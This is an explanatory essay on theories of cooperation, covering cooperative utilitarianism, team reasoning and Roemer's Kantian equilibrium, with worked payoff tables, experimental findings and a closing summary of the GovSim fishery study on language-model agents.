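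The loop isn't circular, because agents judge one another's reasoning only at steps already completed. When they look ahead, they consider only whether others will act on their conclusions or repeat the loop, not whether they would be right to do so. The loop must also end, because every return from step 3 removes at least one agent, and nobody has to continue for more than a few steps after everyone else has stopped. Agents who follow the procedure correctly never remove one another, because they make no mistakes. They keep the same group, stop together and act on the same plan, which makes the procedure adaptable.

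This convincingly answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show how Whiff could find out what he needs to know. Regan says that to "ascertain" something here is only to have a correct belief about it, however the agent came by it. Two strangers in separate rooms might both be willing to cooperate and still have no way of telling whether the other is.

### Can anyone follow it?

Budolfson objects to Parfit that a moral theory has to guide people on the evidence they have, and this objection seems to apply more strongly to Regan. If Whiff has good but misleading evidence that Poof is selfish, he fails to satisfy cooperative utilitarianism through no fault of his own. Regan would accept this, because he is describing what people objectively ought to do, and act-utilitarians face the same difficulty when they can't foresee the consequences of their acts.

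For practical use he recommends a shortcut in which each agent judges as well as they can who is willing to cooperate, estimates what the others will do, finds a good plan for the willing and does their part. In a large population it is enough to estimate how many people of each kind will cooperate. The shortcut doesn't settle how sure Whiff should be that Poof will cooperate. If Whiff thinks that Poof will either cooperate and push or not push, pushing has the higher expected value when the chance of cooperation is above three in eight. That threshold comes from ordinary expected-value reasoning, which isn't part of Regan's five steps.

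Situations with several equally good plans are harder. When the best result requires exactly one of the two men to push, they have to agree on who pushes. Regan would have the cooperators repeatedly pick tentative plans until their choices match. He admits that this isn't remotely practical in most cases.

Regan thinks the most interesting objection concerns the effects of using cooperative utilitarianism as a decision procedure. For example, a mad telepath could be set to bomb a department store if Whiff uses the theory to decide. The theory is adaptable only because Regan counts the consequences of the acts people choose but not any other effects of how they choose them.

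Repairing this by requiring Whiff only to do whatever act the procedure would have selected would make the theory exclusively act-oriented again. If both men selfishly refused to push, each would be doing what the procedure would have selected given the other's refusal, so both would satisfy the revised theory with an outcome worth 6.

Regan concludes that no theory can be perfect. An exclusively act-oriented theory can't be adaptable, and any other theory requires something more than an act, which a telepath could punish. He prefers the second defect because such telepaths are rare and the effort of thinking is usually small compared with the gains from coordination. This seems right for people who already share an aim. A more ordinary worry is that his last step sets no moral limit on what a person may have to do as part of the plan.

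### Agents with different principals

Adaptability presupposes a single ranking of consequences, so that one joint plan can be simply better than another. Loyal agents each have their own ranking. Ada's agent prefers 5 for Ada and 0 for Ben to 3 each, while Ben's agent prefers 3 each. Regan briefly considers prisoners who escape a real prisoner's dilemma although each is trying to maximize something different. He accepts that some people would call this cooperation and that his definition may be too narrow. He adds that such prisoners have parallel interests in overcoming their dilemma, but he doesn't develop the point.

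A weaker test can partly replace adaptability for such agents. A theory passes if, in any situation, no joint plan open to the agents who satisfy it would have been better for every one of their principals, given what the other agents do. This test extends Regan's definition, but he does not propose it himself. It requires no comparison between Ada's benefits and Ben's. If all the agents had the same ranking, it would be equivalent to adaptability.

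Plain loyalty fails the test in the running dilemma because both principals would have done better if both agents had given. A theory that required agents always to give also fails. If only Ada's agent satisfies it, the relevant group is that agent alone, and Ada would have done better if her agent had kept. R3 fails when each agent expects the other to keep.

The test is weak, though, because it allows both lopsided outcomes when both agents satisfy the theory. An example is the rule "do the opposite of what the other agent does". Both agents satisfy it exactly when one gives and the other keeps, which brings one principal 5 and the other nothing. No other plan would be better for both principals, so the rule passes. When both agents keep or both give, neither satisfies the rule, so those outcomes don't count against it. This absurd rule is exclusively act-oriented, so Regan's impossibility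 proof doesn't carry over to this test.

No sensible principal would hire an agent that followed it. We can exclude it by requiring that an agent that satisfies the theory never leave its principal with less than the agent could have guaranteed alone, which here is 2. With this floor in place, a version of Regan's proof works again. If Ben's agent keeps, Ada's agent can't satisfy the theory by giving, because Ada would get nothing. If the theory is exclusively act-oriented, Ada's agent must then satisfy it just by keeping. The same is true of Ben's agent when Ada's keeps. So when both keep, both satisfy the theory, and the theory fails the test because both principals could have had 3.

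Loyal agents who want to pass the test and respect the floor therefore also need a theory that covers how they decide. A version of Regan's procedure would work in this case. Each agent would be ready to give as part of a plan that was better for both principals than mutual keeping, find out whether the other agent was ready too, and keep if it wasn't. Two such agents would both give, and each principal would get 3. If such an agent met one of another kind, it would keep, and its principal would get at least 2.

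But the last step is harder for loyal agents than for Whiff and Poof. Once Whiff knows that Poof will push, his own aim gives him reason to push too, since not pushing would yield 0. Ada's agent, however, still has a reason of loyalty to keep even when it knows that Ben's will give. Regan's procedure excludes agents who won't act on their conclusions, so if Ben's agent can detect this temptation in advance, it will keep, and Ada will get 2. In that case Ada is better off with an agent that will do its part. If Ben's agent can't detect the temptation, Ada gets 2 more with an agent that keeps, so her agent would need a reason other than loyalty in order to give.

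## The Hi-Lo game and the unreliable partner: team reasoning

Bacharach and Sugden each built a theory of team reasoning, in which an agent asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They wanted to explain how people cooperate in games where standard game theory gives either no answer or one that many people find hard to accept.

Hi-Lo is the simplest of these games, and it is the one Whiff and Poof play with their buttons. In the version below, each player chooses high or low without knowing the other's choice, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

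| | Player 2 chooses high | Player 2 chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Team reasoning*, Colman and Gold (2017) describe a fire that has trapped two children in one room and a third in another. Two neighbours get in at different points, and each has time to reach only one room. They can rescue the children in a room only if both go there, so they save two children, one or none.

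### Why best replies don't single out high

In best-reply reasoning, the usual method of game theory, each player works out what the other will probably do and chooses the best response. If Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will choose high with probability p, high is worth 2p to Player 1 and low is worth 1 − p, so high is better if p is above one third. But Player 1 has no way to work out p, because Player 2 has a reason to choose high only if Player 1 is likely to choose it, which Player 1 is still trying to decide. As with two agents who accept R3, if both players expect the same choice, whether high or low, both will make that choice and the expectation will prove correct.

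If each player treats the other's two choices as equally likely, high is the better choice, just as pushing was for Whiff and Poof. Regan objected that this defence depends on the numbers. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, make the more basic objection that the other player can follow the argument too. If it were sound, Player 2 would foresee that Player 1 will choose high and would certainly choose high as well, so Player 1 would have been wrong to think the choices equally likely. High may still be the right choice, but this argument for it relies on a belief that the players could work out is false.

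Saying that the high-high outcome stands out doesn't help much. That gives Player 1 a reason to choose high only if it also gives Player 1 a reason to expect high from Player 2, which brings back the original problem. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They admitted that this was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up. Yet when researchers ask people to play Hi-Lo, nearly all choose high.

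### The inference, line by line

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out team reasoning as an inference that each member of a group can make alone. Slightly reworded, it runs as follows:

1. I belong to group S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that all its members identify with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that they all want team utility U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that joint plan A achieves this and no other plan does.
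5. Therefore, I should do my part in A.

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A person identifies with a group when they think of it as a single agent with a single objective. Team utility is the ranking of outcomes that the group uses to choose its plan.

In Hi-Lo the players' payoffs are always equal, so we can use their common payoff as team utility. Each player compares the four joint plans and finds that the best is for both to choose high, which is worth 2, so each concludes "I should choose high". Because they compare joint plans, the players don't get stuck in a circle of expectations about each other's choices.

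The inference yields no conclusion if two plans tie for best, or if the members can't take for granted that the others identify with S. If S has only one member, the inference becomes ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden therefore treat standard game theory as the special case in which every team has one member.

Suppose that the agents in the running dilemma identify as a pair, and that team utility is the average of Ada's and Ben's benefits. Mutual giving is worth 3, a lone gift 2.5 and mutual keeping 2, so Ada's agent concludes that it should give. If it reasoned individually, it would conclude that it should keep. Gold and Sugden think both inferences are valid but start from incompatible premises, since an agent can't treat itself as a separate decision-maker and as part of a larger one at the same time.

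The game theorist Ken Binmore would object that if the numbers in the table represent what governs the agents' choices, an agent that passes up 5 for 3 must be playing some other game, and we should correct the numbers. Gold and Sugden reply that the numbers represent what each player wants to achieve if it sees itself as acting as an individual. A player that identifies with the pair has a different objective and can pursue it just as rationally. This seems a good reply, but it also means that keeping remains the only rational choice for an agent that still sees the decision as its own. The reply doesn't settle whether a loyal agent has any reason to stop seeing it that way.

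### Why altruism leaves Hi-Lo unsolved

Hi-Lo shows that team reasoning is different from players caring about each other. Suppose each player counts the other's payoff as well as its own, with any weights that add up to one. The two payoffs in each cell are equal, so their weighted average is the same number as before, and the players still face Hi-Lo. As Gold and Sugden point out, a dislike of inequality doesn't help either, because there is no inequality to dislike. Nor does a wish to repay kindness, because when both players choose low, each is already helping the other as much as it can, given what the other does.

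Altruists can also meet Hi-Lo on their way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Take one in which being the only cooperator is very costly:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −3 | 1, 1 |

If both players care equally about both payoffs, each wants the average to be as high as possible. The average is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only one cooperates, the same numbers as in the Hi-Lo table. The altruists no longer want to exploit each other, but each should still defect if it expects the other to defect. Team reasoners who know that they are both on the team choose the plan with the highest average, so both cooperate.

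In the running dilemma, altruists don't need team reasoning, because giving is better for the total whatever the other agent does. Team reasoning adds to altruism only when the best act depends on what the other agent does.

### Bacharach: seeing the problem as ours

Bacharach died before finishing his book on the subject, *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited. In his theory, whether someone identifies with a group depends on how they frame the situation. A frame is the set of concepts a person uses to think about a situation, and nobody can reason as a member of a team unless their frame includes "we". He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both would do better by cooperating may see a problem for "us", while one who notices that the other player could double-cross them may see a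 problem for "me".

Some features of a game affect how likely players are to adopt the "we" frame. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, describe two that Bacharach identified. A game has strong interdependence if it has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other possible outcome, and Bacharach expected this to encourage group identification. He expected group identification to be discouraged when a player could gain by defecting while the other player did its part in the team's plan. Hi-Lo has only the first feature, while the running dilemma has both. Factors outside the game also matter, such as belonging to the same social group, sharing a common fate or meeting face to face.

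On Bacharach's account, people come to identify with a group through a psychological process, not by choice, and he doesn't think we can assess the result as rational or irrational. He claims only that once people identify with a group and want its objective achieved, it is rational for them to do their part in the best plan.

### A partner who may not be on the team

If only some players think in the "we" frame, the second line of the inference is often false. Regan's cooperators deal with this by finding out who else is cooperating, while Bacharach's team reasoners can act without knowing who else is reasoning as a team.

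In his version, each player independently identifies with the group with probability w, and anyone who identifies knows w. Players who don't identify reason as individuals and defect, so only some of the players will carry out the team's plan. Gold and Sugden compare the members to those of an underground organisation who have sworn the same oath but mostly don't know who the others are. Each member follows the plan that gives the highest expected team utility, allowing for the people who will ignore it.

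Let us apply this to the costly dilemma above, with the average payoff as team utility. Under the cooperative plan, anyone who identifies cooperates.

| Who identifies | Probability | Team utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | w² | 2 |
| Only one player | 2w(1 − w) | 0 |
| Neither player | (1 − w)² | 1 |

The cooperative plan has an expected team utility of 2w² + (1 − w)², or 3w² − 2w + 1. The plan in which everyone defects always yields 1. The difference is w(3w − 2), so the cooperative plan is better only when w is above two thirds. Its expected utility is 0.75 at w = 0.5 and 1.63 at w = 0.9. A plan in which only one player is asked to cooperate would yield 1 − w, which is never better than defecting.

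When w is above two thirds, the plan is good for the team but not necessarily for the people who carry it out. A member who cooperates gets 2 with probability w and −3 otherwise, an average of 5w − 3. This is more than the 1 from mutual defection only if w is above 0.8. At w = 0.7, a cooperating member can expect 0.5, while a player who doesn't identify with the team can expect 2.4. The average across all players is 1.07, slightly better than if everyone defected, but all of the gain goes to players who aren't on the team.

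The threshold of two thirds also depends on valuing the plan before anyone knows who will identify with the team. A member who identifies with the team already knows this, so for that member the cooperative plan yields 2 with probability w and 0 otherwise. This averages 2w, which beats 1 once w is above one half. At w = 0.6, the plan is worth only 0.88 when judged in advance but 1.2 when judged by a member about to act on it. Bacharach's formula gives the plan's value in advance, which makes sense for a team that settles its policy before the game but seems less natural for someone who has just come to see the problem as "ours".

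### The running dilemma at low odds

The same calculation gives a different result for Ada and Ben. Each gift lowers one principal's benefit by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so the average rises by 0.5. If every agent that identifies gives, the expected number of gifts is 2w and the plan is worth 2 + w, which is more than the 2 from mutual keeping whenever w is above 0. Telling only one agent to give would add half as much.

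If w is 0.1, Ada's agent should still give, although Ada can then expect only 0.3, compared with 2.3 if it keeps. It should give even if it is certain that Ben's agent will keep. Ada then gets nothing and Ben gets 5, but their average of 2.5 is better than the average of 2 they would get if both agents kept. Gold and Colman likewise conclude that in a standard prisoner's dilemma, a team reasoner who adds up the payoffs cooperates even with a partner who is sure to defect.

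Ada's agent correctly judges the risk that Ben's agent will exploit it, but accepts that risk because Ben's gain would be larger than Ada's loss and the team counts both equally. No principal who hired an agent to look after their own interests would be happy with this.

It does depend on using the average as team utility. Suppose the team instead judged each outcome by the smaller of the two principals' benefits. A lone gift would then be worth 0, and the cooperative plan would be worth 3w² + 2(1 − w)², which exceeds 2 only when w is above 0.8. According to Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014), Bacharach left the choice of team utility open. He expected teams to care about fairness and to prefer outcomes that are better for some members and worse for none, but he offered these as hypotheses to test. He also allowed that a team might sacrifice some of its members, and thought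 group identification might explain why people in nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause.

### Sugden: mutual benefit and assurance

Sugden wants team reasoning to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage, so he objects to both the sacrifice and the gamble. In his theory, a team pursues only outcomes that benefit every member, compared with what each could guarantee whatever the others did. Ada and Ben can each guarantee 2, the same floor that the modified version of Regan's test needed. Mutual giving is therefore a possible aim for the team, but an outcome of 0 for Ada and 5 for Ben is not, however high the total.

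Sugden's team reasoners also need assurance. Gold explains that they do their part only if they have reason to believe that every other member identifies with the group, accepts its objective and will act on the same kind of reasoning. This assurance could come from a public commitment or from long experience of how people in a population behave. Gold and Colman suggest that the condition amounts to requiring w to be 1.

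With w at 0.9, Bacharach's team reasoner therefore cooperates in both dilemmas, while Sugden's defects in both. Sugden's rule protects Ada from getting nothing, but it can also lower her expected payoff. If her agent gave at these odds, she could expect 2.7, which is more than the 2 that both principals get when neither agent has enough assurance to give. Two willing agents may also fail to cooperate simply because neither can show the other that it is willing.

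Even with assurance, Ada's agent would still be tempted to keep. Gold notes that assurance and endorsement are separate in Sugden's theory, so people may be sure that everyone else will do their part and still have to decide whether to reason as a team. Sugden compares this decision to committing oneself to a way of reasoning. Unlike Bacharach, he thinks people choose to reason as a team, but both think instrumental rationality can't give them a reason to, because it only concerns how to pursue goals an agent already has.

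In the later version of Sugden's theory, low can be a team solution in Hi-Lo if a convention leads everyone to expect it. Neither option guarantees a player more than 0, so the 1 each player gets when both choose low counts as a mutual benefit. Gold and Colman observe that this version no longer singles out high, even though doing so was much of the reason for having a theory of team reasoning.

### Do people reason this way?

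Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas played once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach took the split as a sign that some players see the game as "ours" and others see it as "mine". But altruism could produce a similar split, so researchers have looked for games in which team reasoners would choose differently from other people.

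Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose published the first experiment designed for this purpose in 2008. They used five games with three options for each player, which people played once. In each game, one outcome was best for the pair but only a different outcome was a Nash equilibrium. Karpus and Gold give one of them as an example. Both players are in the same position, so the table lists only a player's own payoff:

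| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D | Other player chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses C** | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| **Player chooses D** | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| **Player chooses E** | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The pair does best if both players choose C, but the best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is E, and only E is a best reply to itself. Slightly more than half of the participants chose the team option in four of the five games, and 86 per cent chose it in the other.

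The main rival explanation is level-k reasoning, also known as cognitive hierarchy theory. In its simplest form, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to a level-0 player, level-2 players choose the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the game above, a level-1 player would choose D, which averages 7 against a random opponent, compared with 6 for C and about 6.7 for E. A level-2 player would then choose E. Level-k reasoning therefore can't easily explain why so many people choose C. But the result doesn't prove that they reason as a team, since anyone who cared equally about both payoffs and expected the other player to choose C would choose C too.

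Level-k reasoning explains why people choose high in Hi-Lo, because high is the best reply to a random choice. To distinguish it from team reasoning, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) used games with several indistinguishable options. Suppose two players must pick the same option to win anything, and three options pay 10 each while a fourth pays 9. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, so picks a 10, worth 2.5 on average, over the 9, worth 2.25. Team reasoners pick the 9 because they can be sure of matching on it, whereas two people who each pick a 10 have only a one-in-three chance of matching, for an expected payoff of 3.3.

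The researchers ran different versions of this experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Choices mostly fitted team reasoning in Amsterdam and level-k in Nottingham. The researchers suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced people. The Amsterdam tasks involved finding the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks gave people more scope to pick favourites. If so, a small change in context shifted how people approached the same sort of problem. This would fit Bacharach's view of framing, but it would also make team reasoning hard to predict.

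Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden (2013) also got mixed results with eleven games in which pairs tried to choose the same slice of a pie. Their version of team reasoning predicted the most common choice in seven. In one game, two slices each gave 10 to a different player and 9 to the other, and the third gave both 9. There, 74 per cent chose the equal slice, although a level-1 player would choose the slice that gave them 10. But when the first two slices gave both players 10, only 18 per cent chose the slice that gave both 9, although it was the only one they could be sure to match on. Karpus and Gold suggest that these players may have been team reasoners with a different objective. If a team first discards any outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, it discards the 9s and its members must guess between the 10s. This would account for three of the four failures,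 but it also shows that team reasoning is hard to test without knowing the team's objective.

Some later experiments gave level-k more support. Colman and two colleagues (2014) used twelve games that were more complicated, and level-1 reasoning was the best predictor, although Colman and Gold report that team reasoning also played a part. Karpus and Gold think many participants may have found the games too hard and picked at random, or chosen as if the other player would pick at random. They also cite Sugden's suggestion that a population of 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent random choosers would produce similar results.

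Bacharach's calculation with w has less experimental support than the general idea of team reasoning. David Butler (2012) tested it in two experiments, one with 25 assorted games and another with 20 prisoner's dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. The choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but the value of w that Butler calculated for each game didn't predict how many people would make the team choice. This may be because he wrongly assumed that players add their payoffs together.

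These studies infer how people reason from what they choose. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) tested group identification more directly, since team reasoning should depend on it and level-k reasoning should not. In their first experiment, 632 students played ten online games like the one with three 10s and a 9. The researchers tried to make half the pairs feel like a group by having them count words such as "we" and "our" in a short text, matching partners by nationality and political preference, and giving each pair a shared lottery that could treble both players' winnings. The other participants counted words such as "they", knew little about their partners and had separate lotteries.

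The treatment had no detectable effect. Participants rated their closeness to their partner by choosing between pairs of overlapping circles. The average rating was 3.28 in the "we" condition and 3.12 in the "they" condition, and participants made an average of 4.82 and 4.94 team choices out of ten, respectively. Across both conditions, people who felt closer to their partner made more team choices, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Participants also gave the ratings after playing, so how they approached the games might have influenced how close they felt.

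For the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory in pairs of friends. Some then played twenty games with their friend and others with a stranger. This time the treatment clearly worked, with average closeness ratings of 4.53 for friends and 2.20 for strangers. Yet friends did not make significantly more team choices than strangers, averaging 10.04 and 9.63 respectively. Closeness correlated with team choices among strangers (0.25) but not among friends.

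In an analysis they hadn't planned, Thom and colleagues classified 46.4 per cent of strangers but only 20.6 per cent of friends as playing a team-reasoning strategy. They suggest that friends used what they knew about each other to try to predict each other's choices. If that is right, the people with the strongest sense of "we" often started by predicting what their partner would do, as in best-reply reasoning.

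## A shared fishery: Kantian equilibrium

A Kantian player keeps its own aim and chooses the action it would most like everyone to take. Unlike a team reasoner, it doesn't need to identify with a group, and the group doesn't need an objective.

Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, explains the idea with a community of fishers who share a lake. We replace his general functions with specific numbers. Five fishers with the same preferences each choose how many hours a week to fish, and each keeps what they catch. If they fish S hours in total, each hour brings in 72 − S kilograms, so the catch per hour falls as total fishing rises. For a fisher, an hour's work is as bad as losing 12 kilograms of fish. A fisher who works E hours therefore has a net benefit of E(60 − S).

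Suppose the other four fish for 10 hours each, or 40 in total. If the fifth fishes for E hours, they net E(20 − E), which is greatest at 10 hours. Ten hours each is therefore the Nash equilibrium. But if all five fish for E hours, each nets E(60 − 5E), which is greatest at 6 hours.

| Hours each | Total hours | Catch per hour (kg) | Catch each (kg) | Net benefit each (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Nash) | 50 | 22 | 220 | 100 |
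| 7.2 (largest catch) | 36 | 36 | 259.2 | 172.8 |
| 6 (Kantian) | 30 | 42 | 252 | 180 |

In the Kantian case each fisher works four hours less than in the Nash equilibrium and still catches 32 kilograms more. They could catch slightly more by working 7.2 hours each, but the extra fish wouldn't be worth the extra work.

Economists call the Nash outcome a tragedy of the commons. It has the same cause as mutual keeping in the ticket example. If the other four fish for 6 hours each, the fifth does best by fishing for 18. This gives the fifth a net benefit of 324 and cuts the net benefit of each of the others from 180 to 108.

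### Why everyone agrees on the answer

A simple Kantian equilibrium is the single action that every player would most like all players to take. In symbols, if V<sub>i</sub> is player i's payoff, it is an action E* such that, for every player i and every available action E,

V<sub>i</sub>(E*, …, E*) ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(E, …, E).

In a symmetric game, a player's payoff depends on what they do and what the others do, but not on who they are. When all the players act alike, they all get the same payoff. Each fisher who asks the Kantian question therefore maximizes the same expression, E(60 − 5E), and gets the answer 6, so the fishers have nothing to bargain over.

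Kantian fishers also don't have to predict how long the others will fish, whereas a fisher looking for a best reply does. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, point out that a Kantian player doesn't even need to know the other players' payoffs, only that they have the same actions available.

The name comes from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on maxims one could will everyone to follow. The connection is loose, as Istrate (2020) notes in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*. Kant didn't ask people to work out which universal practice would benefit them most.

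### Why the answer is efficient

Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto-efficient in any symmetric two-player game that is strictly monotone. This means that a player's payoff always falls when another player does more, or that it always rises. In the fishery it falls for anyone who is fishing. The same proof works for any number of players:

1. Suppose some other plan is better than the Kantian one for at least one fisher and worse for none.
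2. This plan can't have everyone fish for the same number of hours, because 6 hours is the best such plan for everyone.
3. So some fish more than others. Take a fisher who fishes least. This fisher must still get at least 180, and so must be fishing, since staying at home brings 0.
4. Now cut everyone else's hours to match this fisher's. The others are fishing less, so this fisher's net benefit rises above 180.
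5. But everyone is now fishing for the same number of hours, and no plan of that kind brings anyone more than 180. So the supposed plan can't exist.

If payoffs rise when others do more, as with gifts of tickets, the proof instead starts with the player who does the most. Roemer has a second proof for concave payoff functions, in which replacing everyone's action with the average never lowers the average payoff.

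So far we have compared only plans under which each fisher keeps their own catch. Roemer shows that the fishers couldn't all do better than the Kantian plan even if they could also share out the fish differently. In our example, the five net benefits add up to S(60 − S), which is never more than 900, and the Kantian plan already reaches that total by giving each fisher 180.

This is surprising, because a Kantian fisher does not care about the others. Suppose all five are fishing for 6 hours and one considers a seventh. If only that fisher worked the extra hour, that fisher would gain 23 and the other four would lose 6 each, or 24 in total. An ordinary self-interested fisher would ignore the others' loss. A Kantian fisher imagines all five working the extra hour. This fisher would then lose 28 because of the others' extra hours, turning the gain of 23 into a loss of 5. The Kantian fisher therefore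 takes the harm of overfishing into account by imagining the others inflicting it too.

A Kantian equilibrium can be inefficient when a game is not monotone. In one of Roemer's examples, a couple want to spend the evening together, but she prefers dancing and he prefers boxing. With one set of payoffs, each gets 1 if they meet at their own favourite event and 0.75 if they meet at the other's. If they end up apart, each gets 0.01 at their own favourite and 0 at the other's. To make the game symmetric, Roemer counts "go to my own favourite" as the same action for both. If they must act alike, they do best when each chooses their own favourite slightly more than half the time, which gives each 0.44 on average. Both would do better if they went to the boxing together, where she would get 0.75 and he would get 1.

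Kantian agents may also cooperate only part of the time. In the running dilemma, suppose again that a lone keeper's principal receives 7 instead of 5. If both agents give with probability p, each principal can expect 2 + 3p − 2p². This reaches its maximum of 3.125 when p is three quarters, slightly more than the 3 from mutual giving. Agents who randomize separately can't achieve the higher 3.5 from a shared coin toss.

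### The multiplicative and additive versions

Players who differ will usually disagree about which single action everyone should take, and then no simple Kantian equilibrium exists. Roemer (2012) therefore defines two more general tests in *Kantian optimization*. A set of actions, one per player, passes each test if no player would like everyone to change in the same way.

In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no player would like everyone to multiply their effort by the same factor. For every player i and every r ≥ 0,

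V<sub>i</sub>(E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub>) ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(rE<sub>1</sub>, …, rE<sub>n</sub>).

In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player would like everyone to add or subtract the same amount. For every player i and every r that leaves nobody's effort below zero,

V<sub>i</sub>(E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub>) ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(E<sub>1</sub> + r, …, E<sub>n</sub> + r).

Six hours each passes both tests. Ten hours each fails both, because every fisher would prefer that everyone multiply their hours by 0.6 or subtract 4. Zero hours each is wasteful but still passes the multiplicative test, since any multiple of zero is zero. Roemer's efficiency result therefore covers only positive efforts, and the outcome can depend on which level of action counts as zero (the reference point).

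The two tests suit different ways of sharing. If each fisher keeps their own catch, multiplying everyone's hours by the same factor leaves each fisher's share of the total unchanged. If hunters divide the meat equally and everyone works an extra hour, each hunter gets an equal share of the extra meat. In both cases, each person compares the burden of an hour's work with what one more hour adds to the group's total. The two are equal in an efficient plan.

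### The same preferences, a different way of choosing

Roemer's central claim is that people can cooperate without caring about one another. They can keep their self-regarding preferences and change only how they optimize.

Roemer's example is two early hunters who can catch a deer only by working together. "I cooperate with you because the deer will feed me," he writes, and I needn't care that it will feed you too. In an earlier version of the theory, by Brekke and colleagues, each person asks which action would maximize social welfare if everyone took it. In Roemer's version, each person asks which action would be best for themselves if everyone took it. The two versions give identical fishers the same answer, but can give different answers when people differ.

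But a fisher who wants only their own net benefit could get 324 by fishing for 18 hours while the others fish for 6. The Kantian question leaves out this option, and nothing in the fisher's preferences explains why. Istrate reports that the philosopher Jon Elster regards this as magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice could make others choose the same. Roemer appeals to trust and to a recognition that "we are all in the same boat", but neither gives a self-interested fisher a reason to prefer 180 to 324 when they are sure the others will hold back.

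Some people do seem to ask the question. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre had participants choose between a circle and a square in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Two circles paid €10 each and two squares €6 each, while a lone square paid €15 and a lone circle €1. Of 46 participants, 13 chose the circle. In a second version with the same payoffs, the temperature in Istanbul replaced the other player's choice, and all 20 participants chose the square. So those who chose the circle in the first version probably weren't just confused about the payoffs.

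Across several such experiments, cooperators most often said they cooperated because their joint earnings would be higher. The second most common reason was that they would like everybody to make the same choice, and only a few mentioned helping others at a cost to themselves. This supports Roemer's view that altruism isn't the main explanation, but the most common reason sounds more like team reasoning than Kantian optimization.

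Roemer also cites a trust game in which the first player may send money to a second, who receives a multiple of it and may return some. A risk-averse Kantian who didn't yet know which role they would play would want the first player to send everything and the second to return half of the resulting total. In 3 of 34 pairs both players did this, and in 8 more the first player sent everything but the second didn't return half. Roemer takes this as evidence that a significant number of people may be Kantian optimizers. The evidence is weak, because a first player who expected a generous return would also send everything.

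### How Kantian equilibria relate to team reasoning

The Kantian question and team reasoning lead to the same choices in the simplest cases. Under both, Ada's and Ben's agents give, and the players of Hi-Lo choose high. Istrate compares the two in general and concludes that Kantian equilibria are a proper subset of team-reasoning equilibria. Any Kantian equilibrium could be some team's best plan, but teams can also choose plans that aren't Kantian.

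This is because team utility can take almost any form. Istrate requires only that a team rank one plan above another if it is better for some members and worse for none. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents form a team that counts Ada's benefits ten times as heavily as Ben's. Its best plan is for Ada's agent to keep and Ben's to give, which scores 50, compared with 33 for mutual giving. Any efficient outcome can be a team's best plan under suitable weights or a suitable ranking. Sugden's requirement of mutual benefit would rule out the plan in which only Ben's agent gives.

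Kantian agents can't favour Ada in this way. Istrate represents them as copies of one program that can share random numbers. Each copy is told which player it acts for, but may use this information only in ways that treat the players symmetrically, so a lopsided outcome must be as likely to favour Ben as Ada. With the original numbers, Kantian agents prefer mutual giving to a fair toss between the two lopsided outcomes, but they prefer the toss if a lone keeper's principal gets 7. A team that added up the benefits would be indifferent between the toss and having Ben's agent give every time.

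The result depends on how freely the programs can use their identities. Istrate also considers a looser definition in which each copy can use its identity in any way, and under that definition the two classes of equilibria coincide. Istrate's definition also requires every Kantian plan to be efficient, but Roemer's doesn't. The couple who choose their own favourite events about half the time are in a simple Kantian equilibrium on Roemer's definition, but no team of the kind Istrate describes would pick that plan. So the subset claim holds for Istrate's extension of the theory, but not for everything Roemer calls Kantian.

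Kantian players can also fail to coordinate when several common actions are equally good. In the game with three 10s and a 9, each player would like both to pick the same 10, but the Kantian question has three equally good answers. Istrate shows that with r equally good actions and n players, the expected payoff can be as little as 1/r<sup>n−1</sup> of what the players would get by coordinating. A Kantian who realized that nobody could tell the 10s apart would want everyone to pick the 9, as team reasoners do.

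### Telling language models what would happen if everyone overfished

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple form of universalization on AI agents. In its simulation, GovSim, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's choices and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. The agents can therefore catch 10 tons each every month, or 120 tons each over the simulated year, without depleting the lake. Two other scenarios, with a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

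The researchers tested 15 models, running each scenario five times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month.

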